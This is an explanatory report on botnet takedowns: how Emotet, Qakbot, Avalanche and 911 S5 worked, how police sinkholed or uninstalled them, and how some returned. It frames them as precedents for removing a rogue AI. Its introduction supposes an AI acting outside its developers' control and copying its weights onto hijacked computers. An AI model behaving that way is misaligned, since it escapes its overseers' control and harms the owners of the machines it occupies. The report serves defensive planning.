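# Botnet takedowns and sinkholing as precedents for removing a rogue AI from hijacked computers

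## What is a botnet, and what does a takedown take away?

A botnet is a network of computers that someone controls remotely through malicious software (malware). Each infected machine is a bot. The machines usually belong to people and firms who do not know about the infection, and a large botnet may have millions of them. Operators use botnets to send spam, steal passwords, knock websites offline with floods of traffic and install further malware for paying customers. A takedown is a coordinated action that deprives the operator of control over the network. Police forces, technology companies and non-profit groups have carried out many takedowns and continue to do so. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reported that Europol and nine countries had just dismantled the networks behind three malware families, CastleRAT,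 Gootloader and StealC.

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developers and users. To run a copy of itself, it needs its weights, the file of learned numbers that training produces, and hardware to run them on. If it copied its weights to hijacked machines, it would, like a botnet's malware, be unwanted software on computers whose owners don't know it is there. Kepner, Bernays and colleagues, network researchers many of whom work at MIT, describe botnets as essentially "distributed computing infrastructure". They also warn that "bot" can mean a chatbot, but in botnet work it means the infected computer. Nobody has yet removed a rogue AI from machines in the wild, but botnet takedowns have a long and fairly well documented record.

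### One computer, from infection to first instruction

Emotet, a botnet that authorities from eight countries disrupted in January 2021, is a convenient example because an FBI agent described under oath how it worked, in the affidavit attached to the FBI's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021). The infection usually began with an email. The senders posed as businesses with an invoice or a shipping notice, or offered information about COVID-19, according to *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), a press release from Eurojust and Europol, the EU's agencies for judicial and police cooperation. The email carried a Word document or a link to one. If the recipient opened it and agreed to "enable macros" (small programs stored inside a document), hidden code ran and installed Emotet, typically without the owner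 noticing.

The new bot then had to reach a command server, from which bots fetch instructions or new code. Security writers call this a C2 or C&C server. Emotet's program contained the numeric internet addresses of dozens of servers, together with keys for encrypting messages to them. Roughly every fifteen minutes, the bot tried these addresses in turn. They led to a first tier of relays, none of which belonged to the operators. Most were web servers that the criminals had hacked, apparently without their owners' knowledge. The first tier forwarded messages to a second, which the criminals rented, and the second forwarded them to a third, which held the control panels. An investigator who took apart one infected PC would therefore find only the addresses of the first tier.

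The administrators of Qakbot, a botnet of similar purpose, turned some of the infected PCs into relays for the rest by having them download an extra module. In *Identification and Disruption of QakBot Infrastructure* (2023), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI counted 853 of these "supernodes" in 63 countries in June 2023 and noted that the set changed frequently. Blocking one relay did little to hinder the operators.

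Once the channel was open, Emotet's operators could instruct the bot to download a newer version of Emotet or a different program, such as ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Malware that installs other malware is called a loader, and Emotet's operators rented theirs out to other criminal groups, so the harm to a computer's owner depended on who was renting. In 2017 an Emotet infection disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and caused more than $1.4 million in losses. Because of this renting, a bot may also hold several hostile programs from unrelated criminals, only one of which the botnet's operator controls.

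Some operators sell the machine's internet connection instead. A residential proxy is a home device that relays other people's traffic, which then seems to come from that home. Krebs on Security's *‘Operation Endgame’ Hits Malware Delivery Platforms* (2024) describes 911 S5, which allegedly turned computers running "free VPN" products (a VPN is a privacy tool that hides a user's address) into relays that other criminals used to commit fraud.

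### How a bot finds its controller

According to Leder, Werner and Martini in *Proactive Botnet Countermeasures*, a botnet needs a way for bots to locate whoever commands them and a protocol for passing the commands on. Much of what defenders can do depends on how the bots locate their commander. The three main methods are using fixed addresses, computing new domain names with an algorithm, and asking other bots.

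When a botnet uses fixed addresses, the malware contains the location of its command server. The straightforward remedy is to switch that server off. Leder and colleagues say this works only if the botnet is centralised, defenders know where the server is, and the company hosting it cooperates. The last condition often fails because so-called bulletproof hosting firms ignore complaints, or move the server to a partner firm when pressure rises.

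The alternative is a sinkhole, a server that defenders run and redirect bots to, so that the bots report there and get no criminal instructions. It works because the bots open the connection themselves. If every bot in a network carries the same domain name, each one looks up the name's numeric address in the domain name system, the internet's directory, before connecting. Defenders, usually with a court order, have the directory entry changed, so that at the next check-in the bot gets the sinkhole's address and connects there, without anyone touching the infected computer. If the malware carries a numeric address and no name, as Emotet's did, defenders have no directory entry to change and must take over the machine at that address or persuade network operators to reroute the traffic bound for it.

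A sinkhole also produces a list of victims. Shadowserver, a non-profit foundation that runs many sinkholes, gives a sample record from March 2022 in its training slides, *Sinkhole Events & Sinkhole HTTP Reports* (2022). The record lists an Android device in Blantyre, Malawi, with the time of its connection, its internet address, its network and the name of the malware. Shadowserver sends such records to network operators and national response teams, who can work out which customer to warn. Under a warrant against the Kelihos botnet, US agents likewise redirected the bots to a "substitute server" and recorded their addresses. The Justice Department said the aim was to let internet providers and others help remove the malware.

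#### Names computed by an algorithm

A fixed address is easy to find and seize, so malware authors turned to domain-generation algorithms. These compute a list of domain names from an input that the operator and every bot share, often the date. *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints* (Le Pochat, Van hamme and colleagues, 2020) describes algorithms that generate up to thousands of names a day.

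If the algorithm generates 1,000 domain names a day, every bot computes the same 1,000 and tries to contact them. The operator computes them too, registers one in advance and puts a command server there. The bots try the names until they reach that server. To keep the operator out, defenders have to register or block all 1,000 names every day, or 365,000 a year, because the operator needs only one. If defenders only want to count the bots, a sinkhole costs much less, because they can register just one of the day's names and point it at their own server, which the bots will contact as they work through the list.

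Defenders can block domain names in advance if the algorithm that generates them depends only on the date. Researchers who extract the algorithm from a captured copy of the malware can compute next year's names today. Microsoft's *New action to disrupt world’s largest online criminal network* reports that the company did this in 2020 with Necurs, a botnet that had infected more than nine million computers. Microsoft predicted over six million names for the following 25 months, about 8,000 a day, and gave them to the domain registries in each country to block. Some malware developers have made such prediction impossible. The malware family Bedep used exchange rates as an input, so nobody, including its operator, could compute the names until the rates were known.

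The largest effort of this kind targeted Avalanche, a criminal hosting service that ran the command channels of 21 malware families until an international operation dismantled it in November 2016. Investigators dealt with more than 4.3 million domain names over four yearly rounds. Most were unregistered, and the registries blocked them. The authorities seized names whose registrants looked malicious and pointed them at Shadowserver's sinkholes, but left alone those whose registrants looked innocent.

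Short generated names can coincide with real words or abbreviations, and so with real websites. In the 2017 round, prosecutors had to judge 2,542 registered names by hand, and more than half of them (1,397) were benign. A mistake can shut down a stranger's website or let the operator regain control of the botnet. Le Pochat and colleagues built a machine-learning classifier to share the work with human investigators. It cut the manual effort by 76.9% in the 2019 round, and the combined method had reached 97.6% accuracy on the two earlier rounds. At that accuracy, judging thousands of names would still produce dozens of mistakes.

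#### Other bots

In a peer-to-peer botnet, the machines pass instructions to one another instead of relying on a central server. Each keeps a peer list, which records other bots it can contact. The operator gives a command to a few machines, and they pass it on. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, explains that ordinary sinkholing fails against this design because there is no single server to redirect the bots away from. Defenders have to get their own machines onto the peer lists instead. A botnet can also combine this design with others. Conficker, a worm of the late 2000s, used both peer-to-peer links and constantly changing domain names, so a takedown that closed only one of these routes would have left the other open.

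### Four things a takedown may remove

Operations called "takedowns" have very different results, so it helps to consider separately how each one affects the command channel, the malware on each machine, the security hole that let the malware in, and the operator's freedom and money.

Seizing servers and sinkholing domain names removes the command channel, so the operator can no longer send orders or new code. This is a large gain against a loader, which installs nothing new without orders. But the machines stay infected. In January 2020, more than three years after the Avalanche operation, infected machines at over two million internet addresses were still trying to contact the network, which is why the authorities had to keep blocking domain names year after year. A bot may also stay active after it loses contact. Leder and colleagues point out that some malware spreads by itself or contains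 fallback instructions that run when the command server does not answer.

Removing the malware is the more lasting remedy, and the hardest to organise. The job normally falls to the machines' owners, most of whom do not know their machines are infected. The same researchers judged a worldwide clean-up by individual owners infeasible after seeing many machines stay infected with Conficker despite intense publicity. Remote uninstallation does not depend on the owners. Whoever controls the command channel sends the bots a command or file that makes the malware stop or delete itself. Police used variants of this method against Emotet and Qakbot. Authorities can also clean machines in smaller numbers. *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks, seizes web domains* (Phillips, 2026) reports that US authorities removed Gootloader from more than 100 servers and seized domain names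 that its operators used. However, deleting a loader does not delete what it has already installed, as CISA and FBI warned several times in their Qakbot advisory.

The hole that let the malware in may be a software flaw, a stolen password or a person. A software update can fix the flaw, and changing the password makes the stolen one useless. Emotet mostly got in when people opened a document and clicked, which no command to a bot can fix. It also spread between computers on the same network, so Shadowserver advises administrators to isolate infected machines and to patch and clean them one by one, because a clean machine can be reinfected as soon as it rejoins the network.

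The Avalanche investigation also targeted the botnet's operators and ended in five arrests. Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* describes a larger campaign in 2025, in which authorities issued international arrest warrants against 20 people, took down more than 300 servers and seized over €3 million in cryptocurrency. Suspects who are wanted but not arrested can build new botnets. The 2025 targets included successors of malware that authorities had taken down before, and Qakbot was on the list two years after its botnet was taken down.

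Security teams distinguish containment, which cuts machines off from control or stops further spread, from eradication, which removes the hostile software. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency, defines eradication more broadly, to include deleting the malware, disabling breached accounts, and finding and fixing every vulnerability the attackers exploited. On NIST's definition, taking the command channel is containment, and deleting the malware without fixing those vulnerabilities is incomplete eradication. Arresting the operator is neither, though it affects whether the work has to be repeated.

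NIST has in mind a single organisation that can list its own computers and order its staff to clean them. A botnet's computers belong to thousands of owners in dozens of countries, and no one can order them all to clean their machines, so takedowns tend to contain the malware first and eradicate it late or only in part. The operation against Sality cut more than 15,000 computers off from the botnet's operators at the end of August 2026, but the longer task of finding and cleaning those computers was only beginning, according to CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades*.

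## How did police remove Emotet and Qakbot from victims' computers?

In both operations, police took over servers that the bots already contacted and sent the bots a file through the botnet's own delivery system. The Emotet file, from January 2021, moved the bots to police servers and removed the malware three months later. The Qakbot file, from August 2023, shut the malware down as soon as it arrived. Court papers describe what police intended the files to do, and security researchers who captured copies of both have described how they worked. The court papers and the researchers' descriptions do not always match.

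### Emotet: a police file in place of an update

The operation against Emotet, Operation Ladybird, began with the operators' servers. According to Eurojust and Europol, there were several hundred worldwide, some used to manage bots, some to spread the malware, and some to serve other criminal groups. Working with the FBI, agents in several countries gained access to second- and third-tier servers on their own territory, which were rented machines behind the hacked relays. Dutch police said that two of the three main servers were in the Netherlands, German prosecutors seized 17 servers in Germany, and Ukrainian police identified two citizens who had kept the infrastructure running (KrebsOnSecurity, 2021).

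Access to these servers let investigators see the internet addresses of infected computers and change what the servers delivered. On about 26 January 2021, a police force outside the United States replaced the copy of Emotet on one server with a file that police had written. Emotet regularly downloaded new versions of itself, so infected computers fetched the police file at their next update. Police didn't have to break into a victim's computer, which only had to be switched on and in contact with that server.

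According to the FBI affidavit, the file replaced the malware's encryption keys and swapped its list of criminal servers for a list of police servers. Bots that had taken the file no longer had the operators' addresses, so the operators could not have recovered these bots by restarting the old servers. The bots also now encrypted their messages with a key known to the police. The new servers worked as a sinkhole, which recorded where each connection came from but did not pass messages on or collect their content.

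The file also contained a removal date, which the affidavit does not mention. Hasherezade and Segura (2021), writing for the security company Malwarebytes, described it after taking the file apart. The file, a Windows library called EmotetLoader.dll, first compared the current date with 25 April 2021. (An early report gave 25 March, because the program counted months from zero.) Before the deadline, it unpacked and ran a second library, which was close to an ordinary copy of Emotet. This copy installed itself under a random name, set itself to start with the computer and reported to its server, which now belonged to the police. After the deadline, the file ran a clean-up routine instead. Because it had arrived as an update to an existing installation, it had the file locations that the clean-up needed. The analysts also saw a machine download the police version after being infected through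 a malicious document, so some new victims entered the quarantine too.

For three months, victims' computers ran a working copy of Emotet under police control. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA, led this part of the operation. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that a BKA spokesperson, when asked why the agency had waited, pointed to an earlier press release. According to that release, the BKA needed to identify the affected systems to secure evidence and to let users clean up their computers completely. Hasherezade and Segura had similarly guessed that administrators needed time to examine their machines and look for other infections. The explanation is plausible because a bot stops reporting once the malware is gone, and police then lose their easiest way of finding its owner.

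The clean-up ran at 1 p.m. on 25 April by each computer's own clock. It deleted the Windows service that Emotet had created and the entry in the registry (Windows' settings database) that started Emotet when the computer started. It then tried to move the program file to a temporary folder, failed, and ended the running process. The file stayed on the disk, but nothing was left to start it.

Any other malware that Emotet had installed also stayed. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* (2021) lists some of the best-known examples: Qakbot, the banking malware TrickBot and the ransomware Ryuk. A computer cleared of Emotet in April 2021 might therefore still have belonged to the Qakbot botnet. KrebsOnSecurity warned at the time of the seizures that cleaning up after Emotet might require completely rebuilding some machines.

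### Qakbot: a shutdown command from the FBI

The operation against Qakbot, code-named Duck Hunt, began when the FBI gained access to computers that the botnet's administrators themselves used. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application for Warrant by Telephone Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2703* (2023), investigators used this access to find numerous servers around the world, eight of them in the United States. One of the eight hosted twelve virtual machines with different antivirus programs, on which the administrators apparently tested whether new versions of their malware would be detected. Another seemed to hold 333 gigabytes of email data from a victim company. The administrators' records also showed fees that corresponded to about $58 million in ransoms over eighteen months.

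A federal magistrate judge in Los Angeles signed the warrant for Qakbot victims' computers on 21 August 2023, under a rule that allows remote searches of hacked machines in many districts. The warrant, *Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2023), gave agents fourteen days to carry out the search and let them wait thirty days before notifying owners. Warrants for the American servers and the administrators' cryptocurrency followed on 23 August.

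Qakbot's relays were the infected "supernode" PCs, which made the takeover more intricate than Emotet's. The affidavit that the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) filed for the victims' computers sets out four steps:

1. The FBI identifies the PCs that are currently working as relays.
2. An FBI computer contacts each relay, using Qakbot's own commands and encryption keys, and instructs it to replace the supernode module with one that the FBI has written. The new module contains a new key, which shuts the administrators out.
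3. The FBI instructs the relays to forward traffic to an FBI server in place of the second-tier servers.
4. The other bots, which check in every one to four minutes, reach the FBI server through the relays, and the server instructs them to download an uninstaller.

The FBI used some victims' computers to send the fix to others. The affidavit reports extensive testing to make sure neither file would affect anything else on the machines.

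Researchers monitoring Qakbot saw the fourth step. Secureworks' *Law Enforcement Takes Down Qakbot* puts the first delivery at 23:27 UTC on 25 August. *QakBot Takedown Payload Analysis* (Eckardt, 2023) describes the uninstaller as a library of about 11 kilobytes with a build date of 16 August. The server sent it with Qakbot command 42, which makes the bot run code inside its own process.

The police library's only function was to shut Qakbot down. Different parts of Qakbot on a single computer exchange messages through a named pipe, a channel that Windows provides for communication between programs. One of the messages Qakbot accepts is a shutdown command. Qakbot computes the pipe's name from the computer's name, the serial number of its main disk partition and the user's name, so the name is different on every machine. The library repeated the computation, connected to the pipe and sent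 the command. Qakbot then set an internal variable, its main thread stopped and the process ended.

Ending the process would have achieved little against most malware, because a program file on the disk and a registry entry would have started it again at the next reboot. Qakbot, to make itself harder to find, deleted both whenever it started and restored them only when it detected that the user was shutting the computer down, so a running copy existed almost entirely in memory. The shutdown command on the pipe skipped the restoring, so once police had ended the process, nothing was left to start it again. Eckardt thinks the developers meant the command for updates, when a new copy is already running and the old one has to quit. The Justice Department announced that Qakbot was "being deleted from victim computers", which is a fair description of the result, although the file police used ended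 the process and did not delete anything itself.

As with Emotet, the file that police sent to computers infected with Qakbot did not remove other malware. A ransomware group that had bought access might already have installed its own tools and spread through the victim's network by the time the file arrived.

### Why the bots accepted police files

A bot accepts files from any server that passes the tests its developers wrote into it, regardless of who runs the server. It checks whether the server's address is on its list, whether messages use the right encryption key and, in some botnets, whether they carry a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If police pass these tests, the bot treats their file like any other.

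For Qakbot, the FBI did need the criminals' keys. The affidavit states that the FBI had learned the administrators' keys through its investigation and that agents would use them to command the relays. Secureworks reached a similar conclusion from outside. It saw new servers replace some old ones on 25 August, and noted that such servers could interact with bots only if they had a certificate able to sign messages. Without the keys, someone who redirected the traffic to their own server would have received the bots' connections but could not have given them orders.

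It is less clear whether police used the operators' encryption key against Emotet. The FBI affidavit does not state whether they extracted the key or used it separately. They may not have needed to, because they controlled servers that were already delivering updates in a form the bots accepted, and they changed the file those servers delivered. If so, control of a working server let police send code that the bots would accept, as the keys did for Qakbot. In both cases, police first had to get inside the criminals' infrastructure. A court order to a domain registry is enough for an ordinary sinkhole, but it would not have let them send code.

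Both operations also gave infected machines new keys that the botnet's operators did not have, which locked the operators out. With Emotet, every bot that took the police file received the new keys. With Qakbot, the relays received them. This cut off all the other bots too, because they reached their controllers through the relays.

### How many computers ended up clean?

Official announcements gave large numbers for both operations, and the press often took them as counts of cleaned computers. For example, SC Magazine (2023) reported that the Qakbot operation had uninstalled the malware from 700,000 computers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* says only that the FBI identified over 700,000 computers that appeared to have been infected. Dark Reading's *Sprawling Qakbot Malware Takedown Spans 700,000 Infected Machines* (2023) reports,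 citing the department, that officials neutralised Qakbot on only tens of thousands of machines.

| Botnet | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet | about 1.6 million | Computers worldwide that showed an infection at some time from April 2020 to January 2021 | FBI |
| Emotet | over 45,000 | Those that appeared to be in the US and still infected | FBI |
| Emotet | about 2,000 | US computers that had received the police file by 19 February 2021 | FBI |
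| Emotet | over 50,000 | Systems whose malware police had redirected to their own servers, as announced on 16 April 2021 | BKA, in SearchSecurity |
| Qakbot | over 700,000 | Computers worldwide that appeared to have been infected | U.S. Department of Justice |
| Qakbot | over 200,000 | Those in the US | U.S. Department of Justice |
| Qakbot | tens of thousands | Computers on which officials neutralised the malware | Dark Reading |

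The figure of 1.6 million for Emotet is a total accumulated over more than nine months, during which owners cleaned or discarded some machines and others became infected, so it exceeds the number of bots online on any given day. The American figures show this gap best. More than three weeks after police swapped the file, about 2,000 computers had received it, compared with more than 45,000 that had seemed to be infected. The FBI agent wrote that thousands of machines known to have been infected had still not received the file, and asked for two more weeks. Some were presumably switched off, and some may no longer have had Emotet.

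The BKA's figure of over 50,000 is probably the closest thing to a count of the bots police controlled, since a bot reported to them only after changing its server list. SecurityWeek reported that roughly one million computers lost Emotet on 25 April, and other outlets repeated the number, but it is hard to reconcile with the BKA's. It looks like an estimate of the botnet's size, and the clean-up could run only on machines that had taken the police file. Two days after the clean-up, WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021), a bulletin for water utilities, noted some doubt about whether American machines were included.

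The figure of 700,000 computers infected with Qakbot has a similar problem, and the sources disagree on the period it covers. The affidavit gives September 2022 to June 2023. Shadowserver (2023), which received the data from the FBI, describes a database kept by Qakbot's operators, with more than 700,000 infections in 230 countries going back to July 2019. If Shadowserver's dates apply to the announced figure, many of those machines had probably been free of Qakbot for years. Shadowserver adds that some of the "victims" were probably security researchers who had infected test machines on purpose.

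In its announcements, the Justice Department gave no number of computers confirmed clean for either operation. That number would have been hard to produce because the FBI's server could count the bots that fetched the uninstaller, but a bot that then stopped connecting might have shut down properly or might have been on a laptop that its owner had just closed. Eckardt found that the uninstaller would crash on computers without a certain Microsoft software component, most likely older ones running Windows 7 or 8, leaving the malware in place. She considered these cases rare and fairly harmless, since the surviving bots could reach only police servers or none.

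The FBI's removal of Qakbot also made victims harder to find, because, as Shadowserver pointed out, their computers no longer connected to the sinkholes. Owners still needed a warning, since criminals might have stolen their passwords or left ransomware tools on their computers. Shadowserver therefore sent the historical records in a one-off report to 201 national response teams and the owners of affected networks. The BKA had avoided this problem with Emotet by waiting three months to remove it, but the delay left the malware on victims' computers for longer.

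The remaining totals for Qakbot measure the loss to its operators. Authorities seized 52 servers and about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency.

### What came back

Emotet returned ten months after the takedown. On the evening of 14 November 2021, analysts at the malware research blog cyber.wtf (2021) noticed that machines they used to monitor the TrickBot botnet were trying to download a file built about half an hour earlier. Their tools identified it as Emotet. Its web traffic and disguised code closely resembled the old Emotet's, but it encrypted its data differently and came with a new list of servers.

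Emotet's operators had not recovered the bots that police took from them. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* reported that TrickBot was installing Emotet on computers already infected with TrickBot, and MART's security bulletin *Emotet Malware Is Back* described the botnet as being rebuilt from scratch on TrickBot's infrastructure. In earlier years, Emotet had often installed TrickBot for paying customers. TrickBot was available to help rebuild Emotet because it had survived attempts by Microsoft and the US military's Cyber Command to take it down in October 2020. According to researchers at the security firm AdvIntel, cited in Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken*, the operators of the Conti ransomware had a large part in bringing Emotet back.

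Most of the evidence of Emotet's return shows a new network, which can consist of entirely different computers from the ones police cleaned. Some cleaned computers were probably reinfected, though, because the police file did not remove TrickBot. A computer that got TrickBot from Emotet in 2020 and lost Emotet in April 2021 could have received Emotet again from TrickBot in November. There is no public count of how often this happened.

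The new network was smaller. Black Lotus Labs' *What Global Network Visibility Reveals* (2022) counted about 130,000 bots in 179 countries by March 2022, less than a tenth of the 1.6 million that police had identified, although the two counts cover periods of different length. Security Affairs, reporting on the same research, put the number of command servers at about 200 in the four months after Emotet's return, compared with more than 300 that the researchers had tracked in May 2019 alone. The operators had apparently also stopped turning victims' computers into command servers. These figures show that the operators had lost most of their bots but were able to start again. They are too old to show whether Emotet is active in 2026.

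Qakbot's operators apparently kept up their attacks in August 2023 even while authorities were seizing their servers, according to a report relayed in *Ransomware gang QakBot resurfaces after Feds’ botnet takedown* (Dissent, 2023). US Attorney Martin Estrada had said at the press conference that the seizures would keep Qakbot from coming back. Lyons, a reporter for The Register, called this overly optimistic and wrote that the botnet was back three months later.

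In May 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National and Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted* announced charges against Rustam Gallyamov, a 48-year-old from Moscow, for leading the group that developed and ran Qakbot. According to the indictment, he and his partners continued their attacks without a botnet after the takedown. They allegedly used "spam bomb" attacks, in which they tricked a company's employees into giving them access to its systems, as recently as January 2025. They also allegedly deployed Black Basta and Cactus ransomware. This account is compatible with the report of Qakbot's return in late 2023 if the malware was infecting new computers but the botnet had not regained its old size. Neither source gives the number of bots after the takedown.

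The operation therefore seems to have taken away the group's network and changed its methods, but its members and their customers remained. The FBI seized more of Gallyamov's cryptocurrency in April 2025, and the Justice Department filed suit to keep a total worth more than $24 million. At the time, he was not in custody, and the department believed he was in Russia. The charges against him are unproven. Qakbot was among the targets of the 2025 international campaign, but that does not establish how widely it is circulating in 2026.

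### What remote uninstallation depended on

To remove the malware, police needed a working command channel to the infected computers, so they could not unplug every server. A public tracking site listed about 98 active Emotet command servers before 25 January 2021 and still listed 20 two days later. Brian Krebs, who writes KrebsOnSecurity, told a reader who had complained about a hosting company on that list that some of the servers might now belong to the police, and that the quarantine could not continue if all of them went offline. An infected computer that cannot reach any server cannot receive new orders or an uninstaller. The uninstaller also cannot reach a computer that stays switched off until the operation is over, or one whose copy of the malware is so old that every address on its list is dead.

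The malware also had to contain code that would carry out the order. Emotet had an update routine that ran whatever program it received. Qakbot had command 42 and a shutdown message, but only in recent versions. Its developers had added command 42 in November 2022, nine months before the takedown. When Eckardt tested older copies, they returned an error code, but the police server ignored it and kept sending the same command. In May 2023 the FBI had used a similar feature against Snake, a spying tool used by a Russian state-sponsored group. According to Dark Reading, an FBI program called Perseus sent Snake commands that made it overwrite its own vital components. In each case investigators first had to study the malware closely enough to find an instruction that would disable it.

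Finally, police had to surprise the operators, who with a few hours' warning could have used the same channel to send their bots new keys and addresses. The Dutch police said all the countries had to act at the same time to stop the operators from rebuilding. In the Qakbot affidavit, the FBI asked to delay notice to the victims because the news would probably reach the administrators, who could then destroy evidence, change their behaviour and flee. The Justice Department announced the operation on 29 August, four days after the first uninstallers went out.

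Secrecy mattered much less once a bot had accepted new keys. Researchers found the removal date in the Emotet file soon after the seizures and published it. The operators could read about it months in advance, but they could no longer use Emotet to cancel the removal.

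## What stays on the machines when only the servers are seized, as with 911 S5?

Police removed Emotet and Qakbot through working command channels to the infected computers. In many other takedowns, authorities seize the servers and domain names, arrest whoever they can reach, and leave the computers' owners to deal with the malware. The May 2024 operation against 911 S5 is a large example.

911 S5, the residential proxy service built on "free VPN" programs, ran mostly on home Windows computers. Christopher Wray, then FBI director, called it "likely the world's largest botnet ever".

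### How a free VPN became a relay for sale

The FBI's *Guidance on the 911 S5 Residential Proxy Service* (2024) names six programs that connected computers to the service: MaskVPN, DewVPN, PaladinVPN, ProxyGate, ShieldVPN and ShineVPN. Some people chose to install one, while others got one without notice when they downloaded a pirated game or program. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) also traced the service to an affiliate scheme called ExE Bucks, which paid people who already controlled hacked computers for each copy of the proxy software they installed. It paid more for computers in Europe, Canada and the United States.

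For *Illegitimate residential proxy services* (2022), Frappier, Plante and Joly installed MaskVPN and DewVPN on virtual machines at the University of Sherbrooke in Canada. The programs worked as VPNs, but they also opened a second, permanent connection to a control server and sent it a regular signal to show that the computer was online. About fifteen minutes after installation, the researchers could find their machine in 911 S5's customer software and send traffic through it.

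A customer's traffic always went first to 911 S5's control servers, which passed it to the infected computer over a connection that computer had opened. Customers could choose which infected computer to use as a proxy by city, postcode or internet provider, so someone with a stolen credit card could seem to be shopping from the cardholder's neighbourhood. In July 2022, 150 proxies cost $28. US authorities estimate that 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims came through 911 S5's addresses and cost more than $5.9 billion.

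Owners also faced the risk that a customer could use the relay to explore the network around it. Frappier and colleagues found computers for rent inside universities, defence contractors, water utilities and government networks. But when Brian Krebs asked, 911 S5 said that it blocked access to local networks and that its partners' terms of use explained the arrangement.

Antivirus software rarely helped. When the Sherbrooke researchers checked the program files against nearly 70 antivirus products, at most two flagged any of them. Krebs told a reader that security companies tended to class such software as "potentially unwanted" rather than as malware, partly because its makers often sue.

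### Closed, revived, then seized

The US Department of Justice's indictment in *United States v. Wang* (2023) identifies YunHe Wang, a Chinese national who had also bought citizenship of St. Kitts and Nevis, as the man behind 911 S5. Prosecutors allege that he and others began developing the software as early as 2011, launched the service in 2014 and ran it from about 150 servers, roughly half of which he leased from American companies. They say he earned about $99 million from it between 2018 and July 2022.

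911 S5 first closed without any police action. On 18 July 2022, KrebsOnSecurity published an investigation that connected the service to Wang. Ten days later, 911 S5 announced that it was shutting down permanently and blamed data breaches that had destroyed customer records. A grand jury indicted Wang in May 2023, ten months after the closure. According to the indictment, the infected computers were still compromised, and someone could turn them into a new proxy service at any time.

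A new service, Cloudrouter, appeared in October 2023. In *CloudRouter*, a report for the proxy-tracking company Spur, Sean S. (2024) found that Cloudrouter's customer software made the same requests to its servers as 911 S5's had. To find the source of the addresses Cloudrouter was selling, Sean S. searched the web for sentences from MaskVPN's licence agreement and found them in PaladinVPN's. Sean S. then installed PaladinVPN on a test computer, whose address came up for sale almost at once.

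Spur was tracking about 140,000 Cloudrouter addresses at the time. Sean S. doubted that PaladinVPN could supply all of them but could not identify the other sources. Computers left over from 911 S5 are an obvious candidate, since the operators had kept so much else, but Spur reported no direct evidence of this. The revival therefore shows that the operators could rebuild, but not how much of the old network they reused.

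Singapore police arrested Wang on 24 May 2024 at the request of the United States. According to the US Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*, authorities in the United States, Singapore, Thailand and Germany also searched homes and seized 23 domain names, more than 70 servers and assets worth about $30 million. The servers and domains belonged to both the old service and its successor. On 28 May the US Treasury sanctioned Wang, two associates and three companies. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reported that one associate, Yanni Zheng, had allegedly acted as Wang's attorney and helped put the proceeds into property.

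The criminal case has moved slowly. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Wang Yunhe v Attorney-General* (2026) explains why, in July 2026, the court rejected Wang's challenge to the seizure of twelve of his belongings, including a laptop, two phones and four flash drives. More than two years after his arrest, he was still in custody in Singapore, awaiting a hearing on whether he can be extradited. No American court has tried him, and the charges remain unproven.

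### What the operation left on the computers

Agents almost certainly sent nothing to the infected computers in the 911 S5 operation. The Justice Department announced that the operation had "closed the existing malicious backdoors", but it attributed this to its seizure of domains and services. Neither its announcement nor the FBI's guidance mentions an uninstaller. The guidance directed owners to an FBI web page that explained how to find and remove the six programs. Nine months earlier, the department had highlighted the removal of Qakbot from victims' computers when it announced that operation, so it would probably have mentioned a similar step here.

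Owners who knew what to look for could remove the software without much difficulty. Frappier and colleagues recommended uninstalling the VPN through the Windows control panel, then stopping and deleting its background service. This usually ended the connection to the control server, though they still suggested reinstalling Windows. An owner who had chosen to install MaskVPN might recognise the name in a news report, but one who had received it with a pirated game had no reason to think the warning applied.

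On a computer that nobody cleaned, the program could no longer work as a relay, since all customer traffic had to pass through the control servers. It would presumably still start with Windows and try to reach them. Prosecutors described the software as a backdoor through which the servers could send programs and commands as well as customers' traffic. If so, the leftover program could be more dangerous than an idle relay, because anyone able to respond to its connection attempts might be able to install other software.

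Answering the programs left on the machines requires control of an address they contact. The Sherbrooke researchers had listed domain names that MaskVPN and DewVPN looked up. Most were subdomains of names that prosecutors later asked the court to forfeit, such as maskvpn.org and dewvpn.net. Holding those names is an improvement on the situation in July 2022, when the operators closed the service but kept its domains and could come back whenever they liked. Wang's associates cannot put a new server behind the names as long as the US government keeps them registered, but this protection fails if the software also contains addresses that investigators missed.

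The Justice Department thanked Shadowserver but did not announce a sinkhole for 911 S5 or publish a count of computers still trying to reach its servers, so there is no public record of how quickly the infections disappeared.

### Nineteen million addresses, far fewer computers

There is also no reliable figure for how many computers 911 S5 infected. The Justice Department reported 19 million unique IP addresses (numeric internet addresses), collected over about eight years. Many reports gave this as the number of machines. The Taipei Times (2024) wrote of 19 million Windows computers, and SecurityWeek of 19 million Windows devices.

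An internet provider usually changes a home customer's address from time to time. If the address changes every week, one infected computer will appear more than 400 times in a list of unique addresses collected over eight years. If every computer in 911 S5 had changed address weekly for the whole eight years, about 46,000 computers could have produced 19 million addresses.

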